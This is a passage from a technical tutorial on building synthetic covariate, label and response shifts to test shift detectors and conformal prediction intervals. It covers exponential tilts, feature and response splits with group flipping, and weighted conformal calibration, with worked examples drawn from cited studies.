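Rejection sampling avoids duplicates. The tester goes through the pool once and keeps each row with probability w(x)/M, where M is an upper bound on the weight over every possible x. If the rows are independent draws from a population, the kept rows are independent draws from exactly the tilted population. For a linear tilt with covariates between 0 and 1, M can be the exponential of the sum of the positive coefficients. For a linear tilt with Gaussian covariates, no such bound exists, and using the largest weight in the pool instead makes the method approximate.

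The drawback of rejection sampling is a smaller sample. The expected share of rows kept is the average weight divided by M, and this share is never more than the effective share. For example, with one covariate spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a tilt of b = 2, the weights run from 1 to 7.4 and average 3.2. Rejection sampling then keeps 43 percent of the rows, while the effective share is 76 percent.

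Rejection sampling is therefore most practical with a large pool. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, had 990,000 candidate rows and kept at most 100 of them in each of 500 trials. With 1,503 rows and a strong tilt, too few rows may remain for a test, so drawing with replacement is the realistic choice.

### Choosing the strength

Testing detectors on a single tilt shows which ones detect that shift, but little about how large a shift each one needs. A better design fixes a direction b and multiplies it by a series of strengths, starting at zero. Zero strength gives a random partition, which serves as the control. At each later strength, the tester reports n_eff and the largest single weight as a share of the total. The largest share is useful because one row can be influential even when n_eff looks acceptable. With an n_eff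 of 100, for example, a single row can hold nearly 10 percent of the weight.

The grid should be closely spaced near zero. For Gaussian covariates, the best classifier reaches the 60 percent threshold of Singh's classifier-based detector at a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations, where the effective share is still 88 percent. A grid that started at one standard deviation would miss the range in which such a detector begins to respond. The grid can sensibly stop where n_eff falls below the number of points the tester wants to draw, because beyond that a detector may be reacting to repeated rows rather than to the shift.

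To check for such reactions, the tester can shuffle the weights among the rows at random and resample again. The shuffled version has the same n_eff and about as many duplicates as the tilted one, but its weights are unrelated to the covariates, so there is no shift to detect. If a detector raises alarms on the shuffled version much more often than its nominal rate, it is responding to the resampling. The random partition at strength zero cannot reveal this, because equal weights produce fewer duplicates.

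Coefficients are hard to compare between datasets, even after rescaling. Vejling and colleagues rescaled all covariates to run from 0 to 1 and drew the coefficients from the same ranges for six datasets. In their severe setting, they tilted one organization's data with coefficients between 1 and 3 on the first quarter of the covariates, and the other organizations' data with coefficients between 0 and 2 on the rest. Because successive tilts add up, the density ratio between two tilted samples is also a tilt, whose b is the difference between their coefficient vectors. If the covariates were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the variance of b·x would average about 0.8 for the five airfoil covariates and about 7 for the 41 covariates in their crime data. Real covariates are neither independent nor evenly spread, but the example shows that one recipe can produce a moderate shift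 in one dataset and an extreme one in another. Setting the variance of b·x or n_eff directly makes shift strengths comparable between datasets.

### Why a linear tilt favors logistic regression

The main weakness of the usual design is that it perfectly suits logistic regression as a density-ratio estimator. Under a linear tilt, the log density ratio is b·x minus a constant. Logistic regression models the log odds of belonging to the new sample in the same form, as a linear function of x plus a constant, so with enough data it will recover b however the covariates are distributed. Tibshirani and colleagues point this out about their own experiment. They also tried random forests, which gave the same average coverage as logistic regression but more variable and sometimes much longer intervals.

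A method that relies on logistic regression can therefore pass a test with linear tilts but fail when the shift has another shape. Logistic regression had the same advantage in Hu and Lei's simulation, where it led to far fewer false alarms than random forests. Random forests could do better than logistic regression if the log density ratio were curved.

How well estimated density ratios work also depends on the data in other ways. Correia and Louizos found them effective on a low-dimensional synthetic shift but only modestly helpful on photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and fog. At the highest severity, coverage rose from 30 to 48 percent, against a target of 90. This failure may be due more to the number of dimensions and the lack of overlap than to the shape of the log ratio, but a linear tilt on five covariates tests none of these difficulties.

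The remedy is to include tilts exp(h(x)) with a nonlinear h, which still leave P(Y | X) unchanged. For a standard Gaussian covariate, h(x) = −x²/2 halves the variance and leaves the mean at zero. A logistic regression on x then has a slope of zero and estimates a density ratio of 1 everywhere, so it misses the shift. Adding x² to the regression lets it fit the ratio exactly. The weight exp(−x²/2) never exceeds 1, so rejection sampling is exact and keeps 71 percent of the rows.

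An interaction term in h changes the dependence between covariates. With two independent standard Gaussian covariates, h(x) = 0.4·x₁x₂ creates a correlation of 0.4 between them. Their means stay at zero and their variances rise by only 19 percent, so a detector that compares one feature at a time has little change to detect. The effective share is still about 71 percent.

Logistic regression keeps its advantage when the tilt is along a principal component, a direction in which the covariates vary together. The component is a weighted sum of the covariates, so the log density ratio is still linear in x. Tilting this way is useful for controlling how visible the shift is in single features. Suppose two standardized covariates have a correlation of 0.9. A tilt with b'Sb = 1 along their sum moves each mean by almost a full standard deviation, while an equally strong tilt along their difference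 moves each mean by only 0.22 standard deviations, in opposite directions. A classifier that uses both covariates can detect the two shifts equally well, but the shift along the difference is much harder to detect with a feature-by-feature test.

### Tilts in recent papers

Recent papers still mostly use linear tilts. Vejling and colleagues chose them because the true density ratio is then known up to a constant, so they could compare methods that estimate the ratio with a version that uses the true one. Besides the severe setting, they ran a moderate one with all coefficients halved and a mild one with them halved again. In a separate experiment on Tennessee school data, they drew each coefficient at random from 0, −0.5, −1, ..., −3, which gave a vector beginning (−2.5, −1, −2, −1, −0.5, −1.5). There they tilted the reference sample instead of the test data, which reverses the direction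 of the shift. Drawing the coefficients at random gives readers less reason to suspect that the tester picked a convenient direction, but all of these tilts are linear in the rescaled covariates.

Jonkers and Ziegel tilted data on variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Their h(x) is λ times a neural network's prediction of how well a variant will assemble, with λ from 1 to 7. The shift has a practical motive, because someone designing a new library would favor variants that the network predicts will assemble well. At λ = 7 the effective sample size collapsed, and two of the three weighted methods forecast slightly worse than their unweighted versions.

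The network in this experiment was fitted to about 7.5 million variants that were not in the pool. If it had been fitted to the pool, it could have memorized the measured responses, and the weights would then have depended on y and changed P(Y | X). To make sampling practical, Jonkers and Ziegel followed earlier work and approximated the tilted distribution with one in which the nucleotides at the 21 positions are independent. The intended tilt was nonlinear, but the approximate one is linear. Its log density ratio is a sum of one term per position, so a logistic regression with an indicator for each nucleotide at each position would fit it exactly.

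One of the simulations by Yamamoto and Wainwright is a nonlinear tilt, although they do not describe it as one. The inputs lie between 0 and 1. They kept the target distribution at Beta(2, 5) and moved the training distribution from Beta(2, 5) toward its mirror image, Beta(5, 2), which is concentrated near 1. When the training distribution is Beta(5, 2), the density ratio is proportional to ((1 − x)/x)³, so h(x) = 3·log((1 − x)/x). This grows without limit as x approaches 0, and the weights have infinite variance. Exact weighting got worse along this path as well, even though there was only one covariate.

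No tilt, linear or otherwise, can put data where the reference distribution has none, because exp(h(x)) only rescales probabilities that are already positive. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for monitoring deployed models, distinguishes mild covariate shifts, to which a monitor can adapt by reweighting, from extreme shifts outside the range of the earlier data, which should raise an alarm. A strong tilt can imitate an extreme shift in a small sample, where few or no reference rows fall in the region the tilt favors. To create an extreme shift deliberately, the tester has to remove part of the covariate space from one of the samples, as a split on a feature does.

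## Splitting the data on a feature or on the response

A feature-based split sorts the rows by one covariate and cuts them in two, usually at a quantile. One side becomes the reference group and the other becomes the new data. The method needs no weights and never duplicates a row. It also resembles real changes, such as a hospital beginning to admit older patients. The drawback is that after a clean cut, no value of that covariate occurs in both groups.

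Hu and Lei split the airfoil data by chord length in this way, putting the rows below the 75 percent quantile in the first group. Chord length takes only six values, so many rows tie at the quantile, and all of those went to the second group. The groups therefore have 1,049 and 454 rows, which is closer to a 70–30 split than to 75–25.

### Restoring overlap by group flipping

Hu and Lei then swapped a random 5 percent of the reference group, about 52 rows, for the same number of rows from the new group, so the group sizes stayed the same. After the swap, the reference group had 997 rows with short chords and 52 with long ones, and the new group had 402 with long chords and 52 with short ones.

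Hu and Lei deleted the chord length before running their test, but the arithmetic is simplest for a tester who keeps it. The density ratio then has only two values:

long chords: (402/454) / (52/1,049) = 17.9

short chords: (52/454) / (997/1,049) = 0.12

A row's group depends only on its chord length and on chance, so by the selection-weight rule P(Y | X) is the same in both groups. A detector that tests for a change in P(Y | X) should not raise an alarm. Flipping makes the split equivalent to a tilt exp(h(x)), where h is flat on each side of the cut and jumps by about 5 at the cut. This split is useful alongside linear tilts because a logistic regression on chord length can only approximate a jump.

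The overlap is thin, however. If a method weights the 1,049 reference rows to match the new group, their effective sample size is

1,049² / (52 × 17.9² + 997 × 0.12²) ≈ 66

The 52 flipped rows carry 89 percent of the weight. Moving more rows improves the overlap but weakens the shift:

| Share of first group moved | Rows moved each way | Ratio at long chords | Ratio at short chords | Effective sample size |
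|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 103 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 5% | 52 | 17.9 | 0.12 | 66 |
| 10% | 105 | 7.7 | 0.26 | 176 |
| 20% | 210 | 2.7 | 0.58 | 613 |
| 30% | 315 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,049 |

At 30 percent, both groups have almost the same mix of chord lengths, so almost no shift remains. At 1 percent, the density ratio exceeds 100, the limit above which Hu and Lei discarded points in their simulations. Their choice of 5 percent keeps the shift strong but leaves little data for estimating the density ratio. Their test uses some rows to fit the classifiers and the rest to compute the p-value. In the configuration that reserves the most rows for the p-value, only 299 reference rows remain for fitting, and about 15 of those are flipped.

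The tester must choose the flipped rows without regard to the response. Flipping the rows with the most unusual noise levels, for instance, would make the weight depend on y and so change P(Y | X). The chance of a flip may depend on the covariates, though, so a tester can make flips more common near the cut to replace the jump with a gradual transition. If the odds of assigning a row to the new group rise exponentially with the feature, the density ratio between the two groups is exactly a linear tilt.

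### Dropping the feature

Many testers delete the feature after splitting on it, because otherwise a detector could distinguish the groups using that column alone. Deleting it can turn a pure covariate shift into a change in P(Y | X).

Suppose that Y = V + noise, and that the tester splits the data on the feature V at zero and then deletes V. The remaining covariate X has correlation ρ with V, and X, V and the noise are all standard normal. At X = 0, the mean responses of the two groups differ by 1.6·√(1 − ρ²). This gap is 1.60 if ρ = 0, 0.70 if ρ = 0.9, and 0.23 if ρ = 0.99. If X completely determines V, the gap is zero, and P(Y | X) is the same as if the tester had kept V. The gap is also zero if V has no effect on the response once X is known.

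To check whether the other covariates reveal the deleted feature, a tester can train a classifier to predict the group from them. The random flips limit how low its error can go. In the chord split, even a rule that knew every chord length would misclassify the 104 flipped rows, or 6.9 percent of the data. For a neural network that did not see the chord length, Hu and Lei report out-of-sample errors of 6.1 to 7.1 percent across three configurations, about as low as the flips allow. The other four covariates therefore predict almost perfectly which side of the cut a row came from. This makes physical sense because the thickness of the slowed layer of air depends on chord length, air velocity and angle of attack.

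P(Y | X) therefore hardly changed in the chord split, even without chord length among the covariates, so the correct result for Hu and Lei's test is no alarm, or very nearly so. This agrees with the large p-values they obtained with the neural network. The velocity split is less clear, because the network's error was 8 to 9 percent in two configurations and 17 percent in the third, against the same floor of 6.9 percent. The other covariates may predict velocity less completely than they predict chord length, or the network may have had too few rows to learn from.

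In the chord split, the logistic regression had an error rate between 15 and 29 percent, far higher than the network's. A tester who had used only logistic regression might have concluded that the other covariates barely predict chord length. A high error is less conclusive than a low one, because it shows only that one classifier failed to find the group.

If the deleted feature cannot be inferred from the remaining covariates, reweighting the data on those covariates cannot undo the split. Ulichney and Coston simulated a similar problem by letting a hidden variable affect both the outcomes and which outcomes were recorded. All the methods they compared for estimating a model's error became more biased as the hidden variable's influence grew, including their own, which corrects for selection on recorded features.

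A tester who wants a known answer should keep the feature and flip some rows. Dropping the feature makes sense for imitating an unrecorded cause, but then the tester has to find out whether P(Y | X) changed before scoring any detector.

### Splitting on the response

A response-based split cuts the data at a value of Y. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent standard normal variables, and the cut is at Y = 0. At X = 0 the response equals the noise, so the upper group contains only positive values, with mean √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and the lower group contains only negative values, with mean −0.80. The two groups have different responses at the same value of X, so P(Y | X) has changed.

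P(X) changes as well. The mean response in the upper group is 1.13, and X and the noise contribute equally to it, so the mean of X is +0.56 in the upper group and −0.56 in the lower one. Flipping 5 percent of each group reduces the means of X to ±0.51 and the mean responses at X = 0 to ±0.72, so both changes remain easy to see.

The split also flattens the relation within each half. The least-squares slope is 1 in the full data but only 0.53 in either half. In the upper half, for example, a point with a low X is included only if its noise is high. A linear model fitted to the lower half would underpredict responses in the upper half by 1.65 on average.

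The better the covariates predict the response, the more of the shift appears in the covariates. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of X moves to ±0.79, but the gap between the groups at X = 0 is only 0.16, so the split is almost a split on X. If the standard deviation is 3, the mean of X moves only to ±0.25, and the gap at X = 0 is 4.8. The same kind of split can produce mostly covariate shift on one dataset and mostly concept shift on another, so the tester should report how predictable the response is.

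Hu and Lei's response split of the airfoil data has 1,052 rows in the lower group and 451 in the upper, which matches a cut at the 70 percent quantile. They flipped rows here too, because their theory assumes that the same covariate values can occur in both groups and that the same responses can occur in both groups at each covariate value. A clean response split violates the second assumption everywhere. After the flips, their neural network misclassified 13 to 20 percent of rows when it predicted the group from the covariates, although the flips account for only about 7 percent. The covariates seemingly predict the noise level well but not perfectly, so P(Y | X) could really differ between the groups.

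### Tilting on the response

To produce a graded shift, the tester can resample the rows with weights exp(βy). In the example Y = X + noise, this tilt moves the mean of X by β. It also moves the mean response at every fixed x by β, so the overall mean response moves by 2β. Rows with equal responses get equal weights, so P(X | Y) stays the same and the tilt is a label shift for a continuous response.

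Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive the general effect of the tilt on a Gaussian prediction in *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*. If the response at x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the tilted distribution has mean μ(x) + βσ²(x) and the same variance. The relation between x and the response changes most where the response is hardest to predict. With β = −0.5, the mean falls by 0.5 where the standard deviation is 1 and by 2 where it is 2.

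They applied this tilt to AqSolDB, a collection of 9,982 compounds with measured solubility in water. In each of 1,000 runs, they set aside a fifth of the compounds as test data and resampled them with β between 0 and −0.5, in steps of 0.1. Negative values favor poorly soluble compounds. An earlier experiment on the same data, in *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (Lee, Jadamba and colleagues, 2026), used only β = −0.5. The same five people wrote both papers, and they wanted to imitate a change in research priorities toward molecules whose property values are rare in the training data. Testing several values of β is more informative because it shows how strong the shift must be before a method begins to fail.

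As with covariate tilts, the strength of the shift depends on the spread of the tilted variable as well as on the coefficient. For a Gaussian response, a β of −0.5 leaves an effective share of 78 percent of the rows if the standard deviation is 1, but only 37 percent if it is 2.

A tilt whose exponent is linear in the response can also favor the method under test. Lee, Kim and colleagues estimate the log density ratio as a linear function of the response, which is the form of the shift they constructed. At the strongest tilt, their adjusted prediction intervals were 14 percent shorter than standard ones. A tilt with a curved exponent, such as exp(−y²/2), would be a harder test of the method.

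Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, tilts on the sign of the response, with weights exp(b·sign(y)). In Choi's simulation, about 22 percent of the original responses are positive. The tilt raises this share to 48 percent at b = 0.6 and 75 percent at b = 1.2, but does not change the distribution within the positive responses or within the negative ones. As b grows, the sample approaches what a split at zero would give if only the positive responses were kept.

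Choi also varied how well the inputs predict the sign. When the inputs don't predict it at all, the tilted inputs have the same distribution at every b, so no method could learn the strength of the shift from inputs alone. Varying this relationship can test detectors that use only inputs, because the tester can hold the change in the response fixed while reducing its effect on the inputs.

A tester can also combine the two kinds of tilt. Choi multiplied the response weights by a covariate tilt, exp(a·u), where u is an input that controls how noisy the response is. The covariate tilt cancels from P(Y | X), so a tester can set the change in the inputs separately from the change in the relation between inputs and response. Another experiment used the weights exp(a·u + (b + c·u)·sign(y)), which make the response shift depend on u. The result is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, and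 it is useful for testing a detector meant to find changes confined to part of the covariate space.

### Changing the class proportions

When the response is a class, the tester can simply change how common each class is. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, described three ways to do this:

- Knock-out shift removes a fraction δ of the points in one class. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation data in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left the test data alone.
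- Tweak-one shift gives one class a chosen probability ρ and divides the rest evenly among the others. With ten classes, ρ = 0.1 makes all classes equally common, while ρ = 0.5 gives one class half of the data and each of the others 5.6 percent.
- Dirichlet shift draws all the class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions. A parameter α controls how uneven they are.

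In Dirichlet shift with ten classes, each class has an average share of 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points at α = 10, 9 at α = 1 and 21 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, one or two classes usually dominate. The shift therefore varies widely from draw to draw, and a tester needs many draws. In one experiment on small photographs, Lipton and colleagues drew 20 sets of proportions for each α.

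All three constructions preserve P(X | Y) because they select at random within each class, so the remaining fives look like the ones the tester removed. But they change P(Y | X) wherever classes overlap, because they change the relative frequencies of the classes. If the tester removes half of the fives, for example, an image that was equally likely to be a three or a five now has only a 33 percent chance of being a five. If the tester removed only the fives that were hard to read, P(X | Y) would change too, and the result would no longer be a label shift.

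If the tester splits the data on a feature and then drops that feature, the split usually lacks this property. Lipton and colleagues note that neither the label-shift nor the covariate-shift assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both the covariates and the label.

The extreme case of knock-out shift is a held-out class, which is missing entirely from one of the samples. If fives are missing only from the new data, their density ratio is zero, and a method can give the reference fives a weight of zero. If they are missing only from the reference data, the ratio is infinite, and no weighting of the reference data can supply them. Lipton and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data. Their detector compares the distribution of a classifier's predictions in the two samples. A classifier trained without fives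 must assign every five to some other digit, and whether the detector finds the shift depends on which digits it assigns them to.

Holding out a class does not always produce a testable change in P(Y | X). If no five could be mistaken for another digit, removing the fives empties a separate region of covariate space. P(Y | X) is unchanged outside that region and cannot be compared inside it, because one dataset has no points there. An input-only detector should still raise an alarm, but a test of P(Y | X) can detect a change only where the missing class resembles the others.

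### Holding out extreme responses

Chemists and materials scientists often hold out the samples with the most extreme responses, because they want models that can find substances better than any known. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) tested on the 5 percent of materials or molecules with the highest values of a property. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) describes tests on the top and bottom 10 percent.

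For *BOOM*, a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a smooth density curve to the property values and held out the molecules whose values had the lowest density. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the same method, holding out the 10 percent of molecules with the lowest density. If the distribution of values has one peak, this selects the two tails. If it has several peaks, the method can also select rare values between them, which fixed cut-offs at the two ends would miss. Predicting those values requires interpolation, so the tester should report results for them separately from results for the tails.

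Antoniuk and colleagues describe their splits as a concept or label shift and note that the inputs may shift too. Whether P(Y | X) changes depends on how fully the covariates determine the property. Most of their properties come from quantum-chemical calculations on a molecule's structure. If the model receives the complete structure, its input almost fully determines the property, and P(Y | X) stays essentially the same.

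One test in *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* shows this limit. The response is molecular weight, the inputs are counts of 12 kinds of atoms, and the test set contains only molecules above 600 daltons. Molecular weight is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by a fixed atomic weight, so the split on the response also splits the inputs, with no overlap and no change in P(Y | X). A model can fail badly on this test, but a concept shift detector should not raise an alarm.

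Many models fail on extreme responses. The best model in the BOOM benchmark had an average error three times as high on the held-out values as on ordinary ones. When Antoniuk and colleagues plotted predictions against true values, the points for the weak models formed an S shape because the predictions leveled off near the limits of the training data. Segal and colleagues found that the standard models they tested rarely predicted values above the training range. Random forests cannot do so, because their predictions are averages of training responses.

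Segal and colleagues argue that holding out unusual structures often tests interpolation, because the held-out materials still lie within the training distribution once a model has turned them into numerical features. A model or detector that works on new structures may therefore not work on new extremes.

Part of the error on extreme responses comes from the selection itself. In the example Y = X + noise, the best possible prediction is X. Among the top 5 percent of responses, the mean response is 2.92 but the mean of X is only 1.46, because these points have unusually high noise as well as high X. Even the best model would therefore predict values that are too low by 1.46 on average, and its root-mean-square error would rise from 1 to 1.64. This effect can't explain much of the threefold increase for calculated properties, which have little noise. It matters more for measured properties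 such as solubility, and for models whose inputs leave out relevant parts of the structure.

The usual measure of fit, R², can hide such failures when the test set combines both tails. Suppose the test responses cluster around −2 and +2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each cluster. A model that outputs only −2 or +2 can't rank the molecules within either tail, but its R² is still 0.98. This is because the distance between the tails accounts for nearly all the variance. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore compute R² in each tail separately and average the two.

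Splitting a small dataset on the response can also leave very few samples to test on. One of Segal and colleagues' datasets has the yield strengths of 312 steels, so the top 5 percent is about 16 steels. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary ones and checked how many of the strongest 30 percent of this test set each model could identify. Their method scored 0.67 and the three others scored zero, but the strongest 30 percent is only nine or ten steels, so the scores could be quite different with another sample.

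### Faults to check

Four faults can spoil a split without being obvious from the sizes of the groups.

1. The groups may not overlap. The tester should compute the density ratio on each side of the cut and the effective sample size, both for the whole dataset and for the part that the detector uses for fitting. Plots of single covariates are not enough, because two groups can overlap in every covariate separately and still occupy different regions when one considers the covariates together.

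2. Something other than the intended shift may reveal the group. Row numbers, dates and file names can do this, and so can a second column that records the split feature in other units. In a response split, a covariate computed from the response has the same effect. Preprocessing is a subtler source. If the tester standardizes each group separately, both groups have a mean of zero in every covariate, which hides a difference in means. The same standardized value then stands for different original values in the two groups, so P(Y | X) appears to change even when it has not. Using the reference group's mean and standard deviation for both groups avoids this.

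3. Many rows may have the same value at the cut. Sending them all to one side keeps the split clean but can make the groups much more unequal than planned. Dividing them at random gives the intended sizes, but then the groups overlap at that one value and nowhere else. It is usually better to cut between two values and report the actual sizes. The order of the rows in the file should never decide, because it may be related to the response.

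4. The split may cut off the range of the response. In the example Y = X + noise, the best straight line has an R² of 0.50 in the full data, 0.27 in the upper half and 0.12 in the top 5 percent, although the noise added to each point came from the same distribution throughout. A drop in R² can therefore reflect the narrower range of responses and not a worse model. The root-mean-square error does not depend on the range in this way, so the tester should report it too, along with the range of responses in each group.

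## Testing whether uncertainty estimates respond correctly

Many models output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. In regression, this is usually a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true response with a stated probability, such as 90 percent. When the data shift, coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true response) should stay at the stated level, and the intervals should widen only where prediction has become harder. Coverage alone is a weak test, because a method could reach 90 percent coverage by giving infinite intervals to a random 90 percent of cases and empty intervals to the rest.

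Intervals can have the right coverage overall after a shift and still be the wrong width for individual cases. Suppose that a model predicts the mean response correctly everywhere, and that the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in half of the cases and 2 in the other half. Intervals of ±2.62 for every case cover 99 percent of the low-noise cases and 81 percent of the high-noise ones, or 90 percent overall. If a covariate tilt raises the share of high-noise cases to 80 percent, coverage falls to 85 percent, although P(Y | X) has not changed. Widening every interval to ±3.07 restores 90 percent coverage, but it also widens the intervals for low-noise cases, which were already too wide. Intervals of ±1.64 for low-noise cases and ±3.29 for high-noise ones cover 90 percent of each group, so they keep 90 percent coverage under any mixture of the two.

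### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the output of any model into intervals with guaranteed coverage, as long as the data do not shift. The split version is the cheapest to compute:

1. Fit a model μ to one part of the reference data.
2. On a separate part, the calibration sample, compute the absolute residuals V_i = |Y_i − μ(X_i)|.
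3. Sort the n residuals and take the one at position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input x, report the interval μ(x) ± q.

The guarantee requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new residual is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. With 375 calibration rows, q is the 339th smallest residual, and the new residual has a 339/376 chance, or 90.2 percent, of being no larger than q. A bad model still gets the right coverage, but with wide intervals.

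This guarantee holds on average over all inputs. With absolute residuals, every interval has the same width, so the method can't widen its intervals only where prediction is hard. Dividing each residual by an estimate of the noise at that input lets the width vary, and the same guarantee holds.

### Weighting the calibration sample

Under covariate shift the new point is no longer exchangeable with the calibration points. Tibshirani and colleagues repair this by weighting the residuals by the density ratio w. At a new input x, calibration residual i gets the share

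p_i(x) = w(X_i) / [w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)]

The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, is assigned to an infinite residual, which stands in for the new point's unknown residual. The half-width q(x) is the smallest value at which the accumulated shares reach 90 percent. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

We can see why this works by looking at all n + 1 points without knowing which one is new. If point i is the new one, the joint density of all the points is p_new(x_i, y_i) times the product of p_ref(x_j, y_j) over the other points. Dividing by the product of p_ref over all the points, which is the same for every i, leaves p_new(x_i, y_i) / p_ref(x_i, y_i). P(Y | X) has not changed, so it cancels, leaving w(x_i). The probability that point i is the new one is therefore w(x_i) divided by the sum of the weights of all n + 1 points. The new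 residual behaves like a weighted draw from the n + 1 residuals, so a weighted quantile covers it with the right probability. Replacing the unknown residual with infinity can only make the interval wider.

For example, suppose the calibration residuals are 1, 2, …, 9 and the coverage target is 80 percent. With equal weights, q is the eighth residual, 8. Suppose the shift then triples the weight of the rows with residuals 8 and 9, and the new point has a weight of 1. The total weight is 14. The residuals up to 8 have 10/14 of it, or 71 percent, and those up to 9 have 93 percent, so q rises to 9. If the new point instead has a weight of 4, all nine residuals together have only 13/17 of the total weight, or 76 percent, which is below the 80 percent target, so the interval is infinite.

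### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on airfoil data, using the tilt b = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1), 5,000 random splits and a 90 percent coverage target.

| Test data | Weights on the calibration residuals | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not tilted | None | 90.2% |
| Tilted | None | 82.2% |
| Tilted | True density ratio | 90.8% |
| Tilted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
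| Tilted | Estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

The 90.2 percent coverage matches what the theory predicts for a calibration sample of this size. The tilt raised the share of misses from 9.8 to 17.8 percent, but the ordinary intervals were the same width on tilted and untilted test data because their width depends only on the calibration residuals.

Weighting brought average coverage back to slightly above the target. Some excess is expected, and weighting removes the limit of 1/(n + 1) on that excess, which holds for unweighted coverage when no two residuals are equal. A single residual can hold a large share of the total weight, so the cumulative weight may jump well past 90 percent.

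Coverage varied between splits partly because of the smaller effective sample size, and estimating the weights added only a little to that variation. Measuring coverage on a small test set also contributed. Each tilted sample had about 188 points, so even a method with a true coverage of exactly 90 percent would show a standard deviation of at least 2.2 percentage points between splits, which is too large to distinguish 90 percent coverage from 87 percent using one split.

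Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated weights when there was no shift. With logistic regression, coverage and interval length were very similar to those of the unweighted method. With random forests, both varied slightly more, because a flexible classifier finds small differences between any two samples. A method that responds to a shift should also give nearly unchanged results when there is none, since otherwise it may be widening its intervals in response to noise.

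The experiment provides strong evidence about average coverage for one dataset and one direction of tilt. It provides little evidence about whether the intervals are wider where predictions are less accurate. The scores were absolute residuals, so the interval width, which is set by q(x), varies with x only through the weight of the new point, and that is usually a small part of the total weight.

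### How coverage varies between calibration samples

A 90 percent guarantee of this kind is an average over calibration samples, but a user normally has only one. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, studied the coverage obtained from a single calibration sample. They tilted four public datasets (on wine quality, abalone, concrete strength and power plant output) in the same way as the airfoil data and set a coverage target of 80 percent. Weighting made the distribution of coverage heavier in the tails, so more calibration samples gave coverage far from the target.

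They also proved a bound for the split method. If the density ratio never exceeds B and the calibration sample has m rows, then with probability at least 1 − δ the miss rate exceeds its target by no more than

[√(2B · log(4/δ)) + 2C] · √(B/m)

where C is a universal constant. The leading term is proportional to B/√m, so a shift with twice the maximum density ratio needs four times as many calibration rows for the same margin. The bound is too loose to use as a practical margin. With B = 4, m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, it allows an excess of 26 percentage points even if one ignores C.

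The actual variation in coverage is much smaller. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports simulations with exponential tilts, known weights, 2,000 calibration rows and a coverage target of 95 percent. As the maximum density ratio rose from 1 (no shift) to 6, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration samples rose from 0.5 to about 1 percentage point. With 375 rows, as in the airfoil experiment, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 times as large.

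Wider intervals can make coverage more reliable. In the same simulations, thinning the calibration sample by rejection sampling, instead of weighting it, reached the target coverage in at least 95 percent of calibration samples with the least added width. The resulting intervals were 5 to 12 percent wider than those that reach the target only on average. A tester should not count this extra width as needless, because it protects against an unlucky calibration sample.

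According to *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), when the weights are estimated with a model that has a few coefficients and the calibration sample is large, the deviation in coverage is approximately the sampling error that would remain with the true weights plus a term proportional to the error in the fitted coefficients. More calibration rows reduce only the sampling error, so reducing the error in the coefficients takes more data for fitting the density ratio.

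To show this uncertainty in the output, Jonkers and Ziegel let each weight vary within a range around its estimate. They report a band of predictive distributions wide enough to cover every combination of weights in those ranges. In their experiments, the bands widened under stronger shifts and narrowed as the samples grew. Uncertainty estimates should widen when relevant data are scarce, and a single interval computed from estimated weights does not show this widening.

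### When the response shifts too

Weighting by the inputs assumes that P(Y | X) has not changed. If it has, even the true input density ratio is not enough to restore coverage. In the two-by-two example, tripling the weight of Y = 1 raised P(Y = 1 | X = 0) from 0.20 to 0.43. A prediction set that contains only Y = 0 at X = 0 covers 80 percent of those cases before the shift and 57 percent after it. Among the calibration rows with X = 0, 20 percent have Y = 1, and weights that depend only on X do not change that proportion. Restoring coverage requires weighting by the joint density ratio, which is the input density ratio multiplied by the ratio of the new P(Y | X) to the old.

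Choi measured the effect by combining the tilts on the noise input u and the sign of the response into exp(a·u + b·sign(y)). Positive responses are less common than negative ones in the original data, and a second input, v, helps predict the sign. Choi tested all six combinations of a = 0 or 1 and b = 0, 0.6 or 1.2, repeating each 30 times with a coverage target of 90 percent. When b = 0, a = 0 gives a control with no shift and a = 1 gives a pure covariate shift.

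The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell as either part of the shift grew, while weighting by an estimated joint ratio gave coverage between 90.0 and 90.4 percent in all six settings. The table shows results for the strongest combined shift, a = 1 and b = 1.2.

| Method | Coverage | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 75.5% | 1.49 |
| Weights from the inputs only | 81.5% | 1.73 |
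| Weights from the joint ratio | 90.4% | 2.19 |
| Joint weights and adjusted predictions | 89.9% | 1.53 |

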